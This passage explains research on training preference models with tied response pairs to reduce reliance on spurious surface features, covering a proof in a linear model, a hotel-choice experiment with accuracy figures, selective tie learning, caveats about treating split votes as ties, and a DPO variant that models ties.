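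Moya, Semendinger and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model, adding ties reduces the weight on shortcuts, but adding ordinary pairs from the same source does not. The reduction depends on how many ties there are and how much their surface features vary. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and their surface features vary as much as those of ordinary pairs, the weight on shortcuts falls by at least 25%. If the variance in the ties is five times as large, the weight falls by at least 62.5%.

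They also tested the method on a small language model that chose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as building age and lobby size were only correlated with quality in the training data.

| Link between irrelevant features and quality | Ordinary training | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Removed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
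| Reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

These are large improvements, but the data was synthetic, and the researchers built the ties knowing which features mattered.

The follow-up paper *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tie with a margin of zero has no effect on the model in training, while one with a large margin in either direction has the largest effect. Training on the 500 ties with the largest margins under an ordinarily trained model gave 92.1% accuracy on a hotel test with the link reversed, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties.

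This suggests that disputed pairs in the error set could be treated as ties. Upweighting could do the most harm on disputed pairs with strongly negative margins, by teaching the model a minority preference. Treating these pairs as ties would instead push the model towards scoring both responses equally. Developers can do this by including each pair twice, once in each order, at half weight. Some datasets already collect suitable pairs but discard them because the annotators expressed no overall preference.

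Treating pairs with split votes as ties assumes that the responses are equally good, which a split vote doesn't establish. With five judges who are each 75% accurate, about a third of sound pairs also end up in the split group. Treating those as ties would weaken what the model learns about quality. Asking judges directly whether two responses are about equally good would help, as would using more judges.

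The proof also assumes that the two responses match on everything that matters, but people often disagree because one response is more detailed and the other is clearer. If 70% of people prefer the detailed response, a tie label discards that majority preference. Weighting each preference by its share of the judges' votes preserves it, and gives the same result as a tie when the vote is even.

Tied pairs may be more useful if the training loss accounts for ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) modifies DPO to give ties their own probability. In translation and summarisation, adding tied pairs to the training data lowered performance with standard DPO but not with the modified versions.
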